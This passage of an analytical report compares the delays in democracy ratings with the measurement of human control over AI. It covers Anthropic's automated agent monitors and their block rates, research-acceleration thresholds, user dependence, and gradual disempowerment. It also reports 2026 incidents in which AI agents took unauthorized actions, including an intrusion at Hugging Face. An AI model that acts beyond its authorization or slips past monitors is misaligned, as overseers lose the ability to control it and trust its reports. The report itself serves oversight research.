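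Little and Meng would rather collect more countable data, such as how much of a country's media the government owns. Researchers could then detect an attack on the press without waiting for an election. But the hundreds of Hungarian media titles that went to a pro-government foundation in 2018 did not become state property. To include them, a coder would have to judge who really controlled the foundation.

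## Faster instruments and the test of the United States

Researchers have tried to shorten the delay by surveying experts several times a year, recording individual events, listing countries close to a threshold, and forecasting changes. The United States since January 2025 is a hard test for all of these methods because its democracy score fell about as fast as scores do in a coup.

### Asking experts several times a year

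Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) covers the 29th survey in a series that began in 2017. Between 10 and 27 July 2026, 568 political scientists rated American democracy on a scale from 0 to 100, and the results came out in August. V-Dem's experts will not assess that period until January 2027.

The group publishes a plain average of the answers. It doesn't estimate cut-points as V-Dem does, so it can't distinguish a strict expert from one who sees more damage. Hundreds of experts rate the same country, which partly makes up for this because a few unusually strict ones hardly move the average. The experts have also rated other cases on the same scale, giving a hypothetical strong democracy 93 points and a hypothetical illiberal democracy 47. Among real countries, they gave Canada 88, Poland 63 and Mexico 60.

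Small changes between surveys may be due to chance. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 20 points, the averages of two surveys of this size can differ by about 2.3 points by chance. The rise from 57 to 60 between early 2026 and July is barely larger than that. The 12-point fall in early 2025 is far too large to be chance, although it could reflect a mood the raters shared.

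Repeated surveys also preserve what people thought at the time, which V-Dem's data for earlier decades cannot do. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked members of the public to rate past years and compared the answers with its own old surveys. Democrats remembered the past quite differently from how they had rated it:

| Year | Democrats' rating at the time | Democrats' rating in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
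| 2017 | 56 | 63 |
| 2019 | 54 | 59 |
| 2020 | 52 | 60 |
| 2024 | 62 | 52 |

Their rating for July 2026 was 50. In the earlier surveys, the decline came after 2024, but respondents now remember most of it as having happened by then. The group suspects that Trump's successful 2024 campaign affects how Democrats now remember that year. Experts may have better memories than the public, but this is direct evidence that hindsight can make a decline seem to have started earlier, as it may have done for Venezuela and Serbia.

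### Recording events

An event record lists what governments and their opponents did, with dates, and leaves the overall verdict to the reader. The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset, which Baron and colleagues describe, had 5,979 events from 143 countries between 2000 and 2023 in its 2024 version. It sorts them into four types:

- Precursors often come before erosion, such as polarization or media bias.
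- Symptoms are erosion itself, such as repression of the opposition or weaker courts.
- Resistance covers events that push back, such as protests or a court ruling against the executive.
- Destabilizing events threaten an autocratic government and could lead to more democracy or to more repression.

An event can enter a record like this the day after it happens, but the dataset comes out once a year and is least complete for recent years, the ones an early warning depends on. It also doesn't weight events by severity, so a successful coup counts the same as a crackdown on one protest. A country with a steady, low level of democracy can produce many events every year without becoming less democratic.

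For Turkey, the dataset has very few events before about 2012, then large increases in 2013, the year of mass protests against the government's urban development plans, and in 2016, the year of the failed coup. The 2010 referendum on the Constitutional Court falls in the period with few events, so anyone waiting for the count to rise would have noticed backsliding in Turkey three years after that vote. Event counts seem to share a weakness with Freedom House's scoring rules, because both respond best to open confrontation.

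Some records are much faster. The Trump Action Tracker, led by Christina Pagel of University College London, had logged 2,651 actions and statements by the time Nord and colleagues cited it in March 2026, and had classified 704 of them as directly undermining democracy. It is hard to know how unusual such a total is without a count for earlier presidents by the same rules. The tracker also mixes things Trump did with things he only said.

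### Scoring V-Dem's Watchlist

V-Dem's Watchlist names countries that have lost at least 0.075 on the EDI, where an episode of autocratization requires a loss of 0.1. Countries that have lost at least half the required amount are "near misses." In effect, the Watchlist applies the usual method with a lower threshold. The warning comes 15 months earlier for a country losing 0.02 a year, but less than seven weeks earlier for one losing 0.2 a year, which makes no difference to a list published once a year.

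Nord, Altman and colleagues (2025), in *Democracy Report 2025*, put seven countries on the Watchlist as potential autocratizers. One year later, the record was as follows:

| Status in the 2025 report | Newly in an episode in 2026 | Not in an episode in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watchlist | Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia, Togo | Cyprus, Namibia, Russia |
| Near miss | Croatia, Italy | |
| Neither | Cambodia, Kuwait, United Kingdom, United States | |

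The Watchlist therefore included four of the ten new cases, and four of its seven warnings came true within a year. This is much better than chance. About 134 countries were not yet in an episode in the 2025 report. Of those on the Watchlist, 57 percent entered one, compared with just under 5 percent (six of 127) of the rest.

The other three warnings were for Cyprus, Namibia and Russia, which were all still on the Watchlist in 2026. They had neither recovered nor crossed the threshold, so these warnings are not clear false alarms. The warnings will become harder to defend if the countries stay on the list for several more years.

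Counting near misses as warnings would raise the number of new cases caught from four to six, but it would probably also add many false alarms. The 2026 report has 24 near misses. If the 2025 report had about as many, only about one in twelve became an episode within a year.

The method's main limit is that a list based on past losses cannot identify a decline that has barely started. Kuwait and the United States declined so sharply in 2025 that they went from unlisted to having two of the ten largest ongoing declines of their type in a single edition. Cambodia and the United Kingdom are harder to explain, because V-Dem now dates their declines to 2016 and 2021. Either most of the measured loss came in 2025, or V-Dem's yearly recalculation lowered scores that had not seemed worrying a year before. Recalculation is the likelier explanation for Cambodia, whose losses built up slowly.

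The Watchlist's formula missed the United States, but the report gave the country its own section in the Watchlist chapter. In March 2025, when Trump had been in office for less than two months, it warned of "an ongoing attempt steering towards democratic breakdown." The warning drew on current news, while the scores ended in December 2024. When a decline is fast, a written judgment published with the scores can identify it a year before the scores do.

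### Forecasting the next decline

A statistical forecast goes further than a watchlist by giving each country a probability of decline in the next year or two. A model estimates that probability from the conditions that tended to come before declines in past cases. V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, lists forecasts of regime change among the projects he has led.

Such models can produce many false alarms because new episodes are rare. Suppose 10 of 134 countries will enter an episode next year, as happened in 2025. A model that flags eight of these ten and a tenth of the other countries would produce about twelve false alarms, so only about 40 percent of its warnings would be right. The Watchlist had a higher share of correct warnings, but the model would catch twice as many cases.

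The American decline would have been especially hard to forecast. In early 2025, a model that uses yearly data would have had no data later than 2024. It would also have had few similar cases to learn from, since almost all declines as fast as this one began with military coups.

People can forecast without a model. In December 2025, Bright Line Watch and the prediction platform Metaculus launched the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, a tournament with 39 questions about specific events, such as whether a court will hold part of the executive branch in contempt. Participants can revise their probabilities at any time, and the most accurate share a $10,000 prize. By August 2026, 11 of 37 tracked events had occurred, four of them before the launch. The five events that forecasters considered most likely all occurred.

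The forecasters, who had money at stake, also overlooked two events that had already happened. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or accept a civilian executive position. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral who had left active duty less than six months earlier, filed as a candidate for the House of Representatives on 20 January 2026. Although her candidacy was public, Metaculus settled the question only after two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, pointed to it in July, more than five months after she filed. The forecasters still gave the event a 7 percent probability when the question was settled.

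The AI systems were not clearly better than the crowd in every case. Preseen gave a 98 percent chance that at least one state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, and the crowd gave 3 percent, but the evidence Preseen cited was not enough to settle the question. The correlation between the crowd's forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for 2025–2026, compared with 0.88 for 2027–2028, a period that had not yet begun. The forecasters mostly agreed about the future but disagreed about whether past events met the criteria. Even when a forecasting question has exact rules, someone still has to notice what has happened and decide whether it meets them.

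### The United States from 2023 to 2026

V-Dem's LDI for the United States fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term and had recovered only to 0.79 by 2023. It then fell to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, so more than four fifths of the fall since 2023 came in 2025 alone. The country dropped from 20th to 51st in V-Dem's ranking. According to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), V-Dem published the 2025 figures on 17 March 2026, almost fourteen months after the inauguration.

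The table gives the survey dates for Bright Line Watch and the publication dates for the yearly reports.

| Date | Observer | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Bright Line Watch | 67 out of 100 |
| February 2025 | Bright Line Watch | 55 |
| March 2025 | V-Dem | Not on the Watchlist, but a written warning of breakdown |
| April 2025 | Bright Line Watch | 53, the lowest since the surveys began |
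| September 2025 | Bright Line Watch | 54 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Bright Line Watch | 58 |
| February to March 2026 | Bright Line Watch | 57 |
| March 2026 | Freedom House | 81 out of 100 for 2025, still Free |
| March 2026 | V-Dem | LDI of 0.57 for 2025, no longer a liberal democracy |
| July 2026 | Bright Line Watch | 60 |

The Century Foundation, an American think tank, also introduced a democracy meter in 2026. Nord and colleagues quote its verdict that American democracy "is already collapsing." Freedom House now publishes a quarterly *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which gave one rating of "Stable," five of "Under Pressure" and two of "Serious Concern" for July to October 2026. The tracker can show concern while Freedom House's yearly label stays at Free.

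Congress accounts for most of the change in V-Dem's classification. The index of legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, while judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The index for civil rights and equality before the law was 0.82. The average of the three is 0.76, below the 0.8 required for a liberal democracy. If legislative constraints had stayed at 0.86, the average would have been 0.84, and the United States could still have been classified as a liberal democracy if it also met the separate conditions on justice and law enforcement.

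Some of the facts behind this judgment are easy to count and were public all year. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, and Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. These numbers do not prove that Congress had stopped checking the president, since a Congress that agrees with him might also pass few laws. V-Dem's experts judged that Congress had become unlikely to investigate even unconstitutional or illegal conduct by the executive.

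### Objections to the verdict

The first objection is that American elections still work. V-Dem's scores for suffrage, elected officials and clean elections did not fall in 2025, and V-Dem still classifies the country as an electoral democracy. If voters can remove the president's party from power in Congress, it may be too early to say that American democracy has been dismantled.

Nord and colleagues reply that the 2025 scores for clean elections mostly repeat the experts' judgment that the 2024 election was free and fair. The stable scores are therefore not evidence that elections were safe in 2025 or that they had suffered hidden damage. V-Dem will have new information only after the November 2026 midterms. Under its formulas, a drop in the clean elections index from about 0.9 to 0.7 would lower the LDI to roughly 0.5.

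Bright Line Watch can survey experts about elections at any time. In July 2026, 82 percent of its experts were confident that votes in the midterms would be counted as voters intended nationwide, and 94 percent were confident about their own state. But only 4 percent thought district boundaries did not favor any party. Asked to describe the system as a whole, 55 percent chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41 percent chose unfair, tilted elections with weak checks. One can trust the count and still doubt that the contest is fair, as in Venezuela before 2017, where the abuses went much further.

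Critics also accuse the experts of partisanship. Liberty Nation's *Experts say democracy is eroding but their bias is showing*, an opinion piece, cites a media-rating site that places Bright Line Watch left of center. It also cites a 2024 report that political scientists in one of the group's surveys had shown a "pessimism bias." The group concedes that its experts have overestimated the chance of bad events in the past, and it now adjusts their forecasts to match how often such events happened. It doesn't adjust their ratings of the present, which can't be checked against later outcomes.

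The July survey provides little evidence for the charge that the experts are partisan. Republicans in the public sample rated American democracy at 59, Democrats at 50 and the experts at 60. If the experts simply thought like Democrats, their rating should have been much lower. They also raised it by seven points between April 2025 and July 2026, while Trump was president. For 2032, they expect a rating of 72 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. Their forecast therefore depends more on Trump's endorsement than on the winner's party.

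Similar ratings don't rule out bias in how the experts' rating changed, and it had fallen by 14 points in the five months after November 2024. But the public's rating also fell over the same period, though by less, from 58 to 49, according to Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America*, and Democrats and Republicans showed similar declines in April. These surveys can't show that V-Dem's experts are unbiased, because those experts are a separate and much smaller group, but the tests of bias in the previous section found little sign that V-Dem recruits pessimists.

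The four V-Dem principal investigators who complain of "inflated language" in its yearly reports accept that the American decline is the largest in the country's history, and they call it the "big story" of 2025. Their dispute is with how V-Dem's report describes the world.

Verfassungsblog quotes Lindberg as saying that Trump did in one year what took Orbán about four years, Vučić eight, and Erdoğan and Modi about ten. V-Dem's data show this, but some of the difference could come from experts now recognizing the pattern sooner. They rated the United States in 2025 amid intense coverage and with the Hungarian example in mind, whereas few people recognized Orbán's first steps as backsliding at the time. Faster recognition is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because experts have since had many years to lower Hungary's early scores.

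### What earlier notice is worth

Bright Line Watch's rating dropped in February 2025, 21 months before the midterms. V-Dem published its verdict about thirteen months later, in March 2026, when less than eight months remained. The extra time could be valuable, since Nord and colleagues report that roughly 70 percent of autocratization episodes in the current global wave have been reversed, most of them around the end of the first electoral cycle.

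Frequent readings are also easier to misread. The fall from 67 to 53 stopped within months, but someone who saw only that fall might have expected it to continue. In summer 2026, the Metaculus crowd expected the experts' rating to fall to a new low of 51 by the end of the year, while two AI forecasters each expected 56. Bright Line Watch surveyed another 492 political scientists between 3 and 17 October and said the ratings had stabilized and then partially rebounded.

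A yearly index smooths out such swings, but it can be late to show improvements as well as declines. When V-Dem published its low score for 2025, scores in the more frequent surveys had already risen about four points from their lowest reading. If the recovery is real, V-Dem cannot confirm it before spring 2027.

An early warning also does not persuade the people who would have to act on it. In September 2025, 77 percent of surveyed experts called the deployment of the National Guard to Los Angeles a serious or extraordinary threat to democracy, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025). In early 2026, 96 percent saw a threat in Trump's instruction to the attorney general to prosecute his political enemies. Yet Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* found that Republicans, whose party controlled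 Congress, widely approved of this and similar events.

People who accept a warning may also respond in ways that cause further damage. In the survey that Dartmouth describes, 73 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans said it was acceptable for their own party to retaliate if the other side broke a democratic norm first. After Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional districts outside the usual ten-year cycle, California Democrats did the same.

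Congress was best placed to respond to the warnings of early 2025. V-Dem's experts rated its oversight of the executive 3.2 out of 4 for 2023 and 1.4 for 2025.

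## What is measured about human control over AI, and how late it is reported

Several organizations independent of the US government publish ratings of American democracy, though these may be late. No equivalent ratings exist for human control over AI, defined here as people's practical ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems and the institutions that rely on them. No organization asks experts each year how well engineers, managers or officials can still overrule the systems they use, and there is no agreed score below which control would count as lost.

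Only a few partial data series track human control over AI, and AI companies keep most of them about themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, covers one important part of the subject, the use of AI to do AI research and development, and describes the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep pace with the technology.

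Much of the available data comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also released some. Several of the data series concern agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

| Series | What it counts | Who rates it | How often it appears | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
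| R&D Automation Index | The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude does at each level of automation | Anthropic's own models | First in September 2026, with regular updates planned | Whether supervisors would catch a mistake |
| Agent monitoring | Actions blocked and transcripts flagged at Anthropic | Automated monitors | In the same release | Whatever the monitors miss |
| Experiments per experimenter | How many experiments OpenAI's researchers run | OpenAI | Tracked since January 2025 | Who decides what to test |
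| Time horizon | The length of task a model completes half the time | METR | When METR tests new models | Supervision, and tasks much longer than 16 hours |
| Disempowerment potential | Conversations in which users may hand over their judgment | Claude models | One study, in January 2026 | Institutions, and changes in a person over months |

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic uses Claude to help build Claude's successors, and on 17 September 2026 it published an estimate of how much of that work Claude does. The estimate uses a scale that the research organization Epoch AI developed. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning that it completes most of the task from a general instruction while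 a person supervises.

Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. By then more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index is a prototype built from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's own models rated the work. They can read far more records than people could, but they may share the same errors. If Anthropic switches to a newer model, a change in rating standards could look like a change in the work.

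The index measures who does the work, which is only loosely related to who controls it. A team that checks every result and a team that approves them all without reading them would both be at AL4. Control could improve while the index rises if teams add better checks as they automate more.

The August figure was less than seven weeks old when Anthropic published it, but the February figure was about seven months old. Claude's share passed 10 percent in April if it rose by the same amount each month, or in late June if it grew by the same proportion each month. Either way, the public could not have seen this in the index before September. Like V-Dem's scores for Venezuela in 1999, the February figure describes a time before the series existed.

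OpenAI tracks a simpler measure, the number of experiments per active experimenter, which rose through 2026 and reached its highest level in August. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but OpenAI's computing power also grew, and the company warns that such figures are hard to interpret. The count also does not show whether researchers chose the experiments themselves or let an agent choose them.

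### How much people can still check

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screens all their actions before they take effect. Of more than a billion agent decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least 21,000 in total. Leaving aside harmless actions that the monitor blocks by mistake,

share blocked = share of actions that are harmful × share of harmful actions that the monitor catches

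One in 47,000 could mean that very few actions were harmful and the monitor caught them all, or that ten times as many were harmful and it caught a tenth of them. To find out which, someone has to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor stops. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists evaluations of a second, offline monitoring system, which reviews agents' past actions.

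That second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a person. With so many agents, there may be no practical alternative to automated review. But it makes people's control depend mostly on how good the monitors are, which can't be judged from the block rate alone.

An internal study of Anthropic's workforce comes closer to measuring whether people can keep up with AI agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents worked more hours than employees for the first time in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. These hours count computing and tool use, whether or not they produce anything useful. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports the study's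 estimate that, in some teams, reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions could take more than half the working week.

In the same study, agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, which is evidence that people still make many of the decisions. This is reassuring for now, but the waiting also gives a company in a hurry a reason to let agents ask less often. Regular data on how often agents ask, and how often people change the agents' plans, would be more informative about control than the number of hours worked.

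### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known series measures capability. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, and a model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a longer horizon can do more work between human checks, but the horizon doesn't show whether anyone checks the work.

METR also revises its past figures, as V-Dem does in its yearly recalculation. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

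The correction makes little difference to the timing. If horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimates, a 20 percent cut in a model's horizon equals less than six weeks of progress.

A larger problem is that the task set has a ceiling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The existing tasks might not distinguish a later model that could work for 20 hours from one that could work for 200. Polity had a similar problem with Hungary, which stayed at the maximum score through Orbán's first eight years back in office. METR did say publicly that its measurements had reached their limit.

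### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for AI-assisted research, which the company meets if AI helps double the pace of progress. Faster progress is not in itself a loss of control, but, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it leaves less time to check each model before that model helps build the next one.

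In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's earlier evidence. It thought a staff survey in the February risk report provided little information about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

Later polls suggest why staff estimates are a poor substitute for measurement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Productivity and the pace of progress are different quantities, and bottlenecks could account for part of the gap, but the polls can't show whether the pace has doubled.

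Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. V-Dem would put a country this close to a cut-off in the grey zone.

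METR's wider assessment took 11 weeks and drew on internal test scores, staffing data and about 15 interviews. The estimate of 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) covers the period since October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

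People outside the company had much less information. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still make a case that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The three newest models in METR's analysis were unreleased.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic changed its account in the documents for its planned share sale:

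- On 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past.
- On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. V-Dem's rule identifies an episode only after the losses have added up. A forecast can remove most of that delay, but outsiders need to see it to judge it. Anthropic had METR withhold its forecasts for future models. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

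METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the company under review still decides what the public can check.

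Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a law that would reduce this dependence. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees. The proposal dates from 30 November 2026, and for now such access is voluntary.

### Users who hand over their judgment

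People can also give up control in ordinary conversations, without any agent acting on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for three risks: that the chatbot distorts a user's beliefs about reality, that the user lets it decide what is right or wrong, and that the user hands over personal decisions. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic at the time. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send Claude's messages almost word for word.

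One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and another rated each risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe distortion of reality was possible in 0.076 percent of conversations, a higher rate than for either of the other two risks at that level. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

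These figures measure potential, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users actually held distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because users who regret following Claude's advice may not return to say so.

The ratings are less precise than they may seem. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so two ratings chosen at random would be that close 62.5 percent of the time. Rating a severe case as moderate also counts as being within one level. The screening step dropped just over 10 percent of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, which were the most important cases.

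The December sample covers a single week, so it can't show a trend. To look for one, Sharma and colleagues used conversations on which users had sent feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common in these conversations, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but users may have come to trust the chatbot more, or a different group of people may have started to send feedback. They reported the increase publicly in January 2026, about eight months after it became noticeable.

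Users rated the risky conversations more favorably than average, so complaints would be a poor warning of this kind of loss. Public opinion was a similarly poor warning in Venezuela, where people thought highly of their democracy in 2011 while it was backsliding.

The study covers one company's chatbot and one conversation at a time, so it can't show whether someone asks for a little more guidance each month or whether every official in a ministry consults the same model. None of these series measures the wider loss of human influence over institutions that the theory of gradual disempowerment describes.

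### Incidents and the time until disclosure

In 2026, AI agents from several developers took actions that nobody had authorized. Unlike the trends above, these incidents have dates.

| Incident | Occurrence | Discovery | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government |
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | By 16 July. OpenAI links it to its own agents on 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
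| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | | 30 July |
| Google's incident | May | | September, when Google confirms it |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from *Fortune*'s coverage. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after learning what its models had done.

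The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. The incident went undiscovered for at least 44 of those days, and another 10 to 40 days passed between its discovery and the government learning of it. Better monitoring would shorten the time to discovery, and a reporting deadline would shorten the time from discovery to report. For the Anthropic and Google incidents, the dates show only the total delay, which was roughly three to five months.

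Hugging Face disclosed its incident within days. It had noticed the intrusion itself and could announce it without waiting for the developer. Four cases are too few to be sure, but detection by someone outside the developer probably speeds up disclosure. The table is also a selected sample, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered.

Public monitors such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely largely on news reports, so they usually record an incident only after someone has disclosed it.

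### Slow changes and missing records

An unauthorized action usually leaves a log entry, and an investigator can find it months later and establish the day. A gradual change in who makes decisions has no such entry. Anthropic's recent disclosures do include several slow changes that someone could date afterwards:

| Change at Anthropic | When it happened | When the figure became public | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
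| The share of research that Claude leads begins to rise from under 1 percent | About February 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 7 months |
| Agents work more hours than employees | March 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 7 months |
| The value of Claude's internal use exceeds personnel costs | April 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 7 months |
| Models begin to improve about twice as fast | About October 2025 | 5 November 2026 | 13 months |

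The third row comes from Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which values Claude's work at the prices customers pay. None of the four changes is a loss of control, and Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was speeding up its work, so the delays are not strictly recognition lags. They are still longer than the delays for the incidents, even though Anthropic keeps unusually detailed records and chose to publish these figures.

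Most institutions that use AI have no reason to keep such records. Suppose a benefits office in Arden, the invented country from earlier sections, starts using an AI system to draft its decisions in 2027. Officials change one draft in ten that year and one in 200 by 2031. An official still signs every decision, so the files look the same. The system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading the drafts. An auditor could test this by slipping known errors into the drafts. If she first did so in 2031, she would learn how many errors the officials missed that year, but she could not find out when they had started missing them.

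## What similar delays would mean for noticing a gradual loss of human control

By 2031, the officials in Arden's benefits office may have stopped deciding anything, even though nobody seizes power or breaks a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in a similar way, as AI replaces them in one role after another.

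### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why markets and governments serve people. First, people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Second, markets and governments depend on people. Companies need workers, armies need soldiers and treasuries need taxpayers, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep people reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

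If AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply, the dependence weakens. People who earn no wages have less to spend, so their choices as consumers count for less. Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. AI systems may also produce most of what people read and watch. A loss of influence in one area can worsen losses in the others, for example if companies that need few workers use their wealth to influence the news and the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of influence, even if no AI system planned it.

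Rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or other natural resources, are a partial precedent for a gradual loss of human control. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them. But rentier states still need human soldiers and officials, and Norway has stayed democratic with large oil revenues, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil came.

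*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes much the same path, in which people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that save time or money, without a dramatic coup. Bermeo draws a similar contrast between coups and legal, step-by-step backsliding. The comparison with democracy ratings from here on is an inference, not a published finding, and it is limited because fewer people have a reason to object when AI systems take over decisions. Orbán and Chávez had opponents who stood to lose from each step and said so, whereas a manager who lets an AI system do the scheduling takes power from nobody in particular.

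### Objections to the thesis

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, finds no real argument that AI systems would collude against humans. Systems in China and America seem unlikely to cooperate much, and cheap copies of leading models should keep ownership widespread. But a gradual loss of control doesn't require collusion, because competition between companies or countries could push each to rely less on people. The post also asks when humans were ever in control. That question is harder to answer, and it matters because measuring how much control people have lost requires knowing how much they had.

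*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI systems invest for them. Power would then concentrate among a few people, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their owners did not want. Handing decisions to well-aligned systems might even increase people's effective control.

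Others expect one part of society to correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay the money to citizens. Kulveit replies in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that each of these answers is reasonable alone. But if the state, the economy and culture all rely less on people at the same time, none of them may be able to correct the others.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or status organize, as the Luddites did in 1811 and as American screenwriters did when they went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Countries with different laws and institutions will also adopt AI at different speeds, so a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely. These are good reasons to distrust any forecast that extends one trend for decades.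 But people can only resist what they notice. The screenwriters knew that AI threatened their work, while someone who applies for benefits in Arden can't tell whether an official has read the file.

### Proposals for measuring it

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how much popular content they create. For the state, the complexity of new laws could indicate whether people can still follow them. They concede that no outside reference point exists for how well institutions serve people, and that no one knows the thresholds beyond which human influence is badly compromised.

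Most of these figures measure how much people use AI, and using AI can be empowering. According to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a programmer who has AI write all her code has not necessarily lost any power that matters. The post recommends combining such figures with interviews and treats rubber-stamping AI decisions as one sign of disempowerment.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose to measure who can determine an outcome. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way if all its members agree. Suppose a hospital board has five members and decides by majority, so any three of them form a decisive coalition. If the hospital replaces two members with AI systems, every decisive coalition still includes at least one person. If it replaces a third, the three AI systems can outvote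 the two remaining people. The number of people on the board falls with each replacement, but they lose their ability to block a decision together only with the third.

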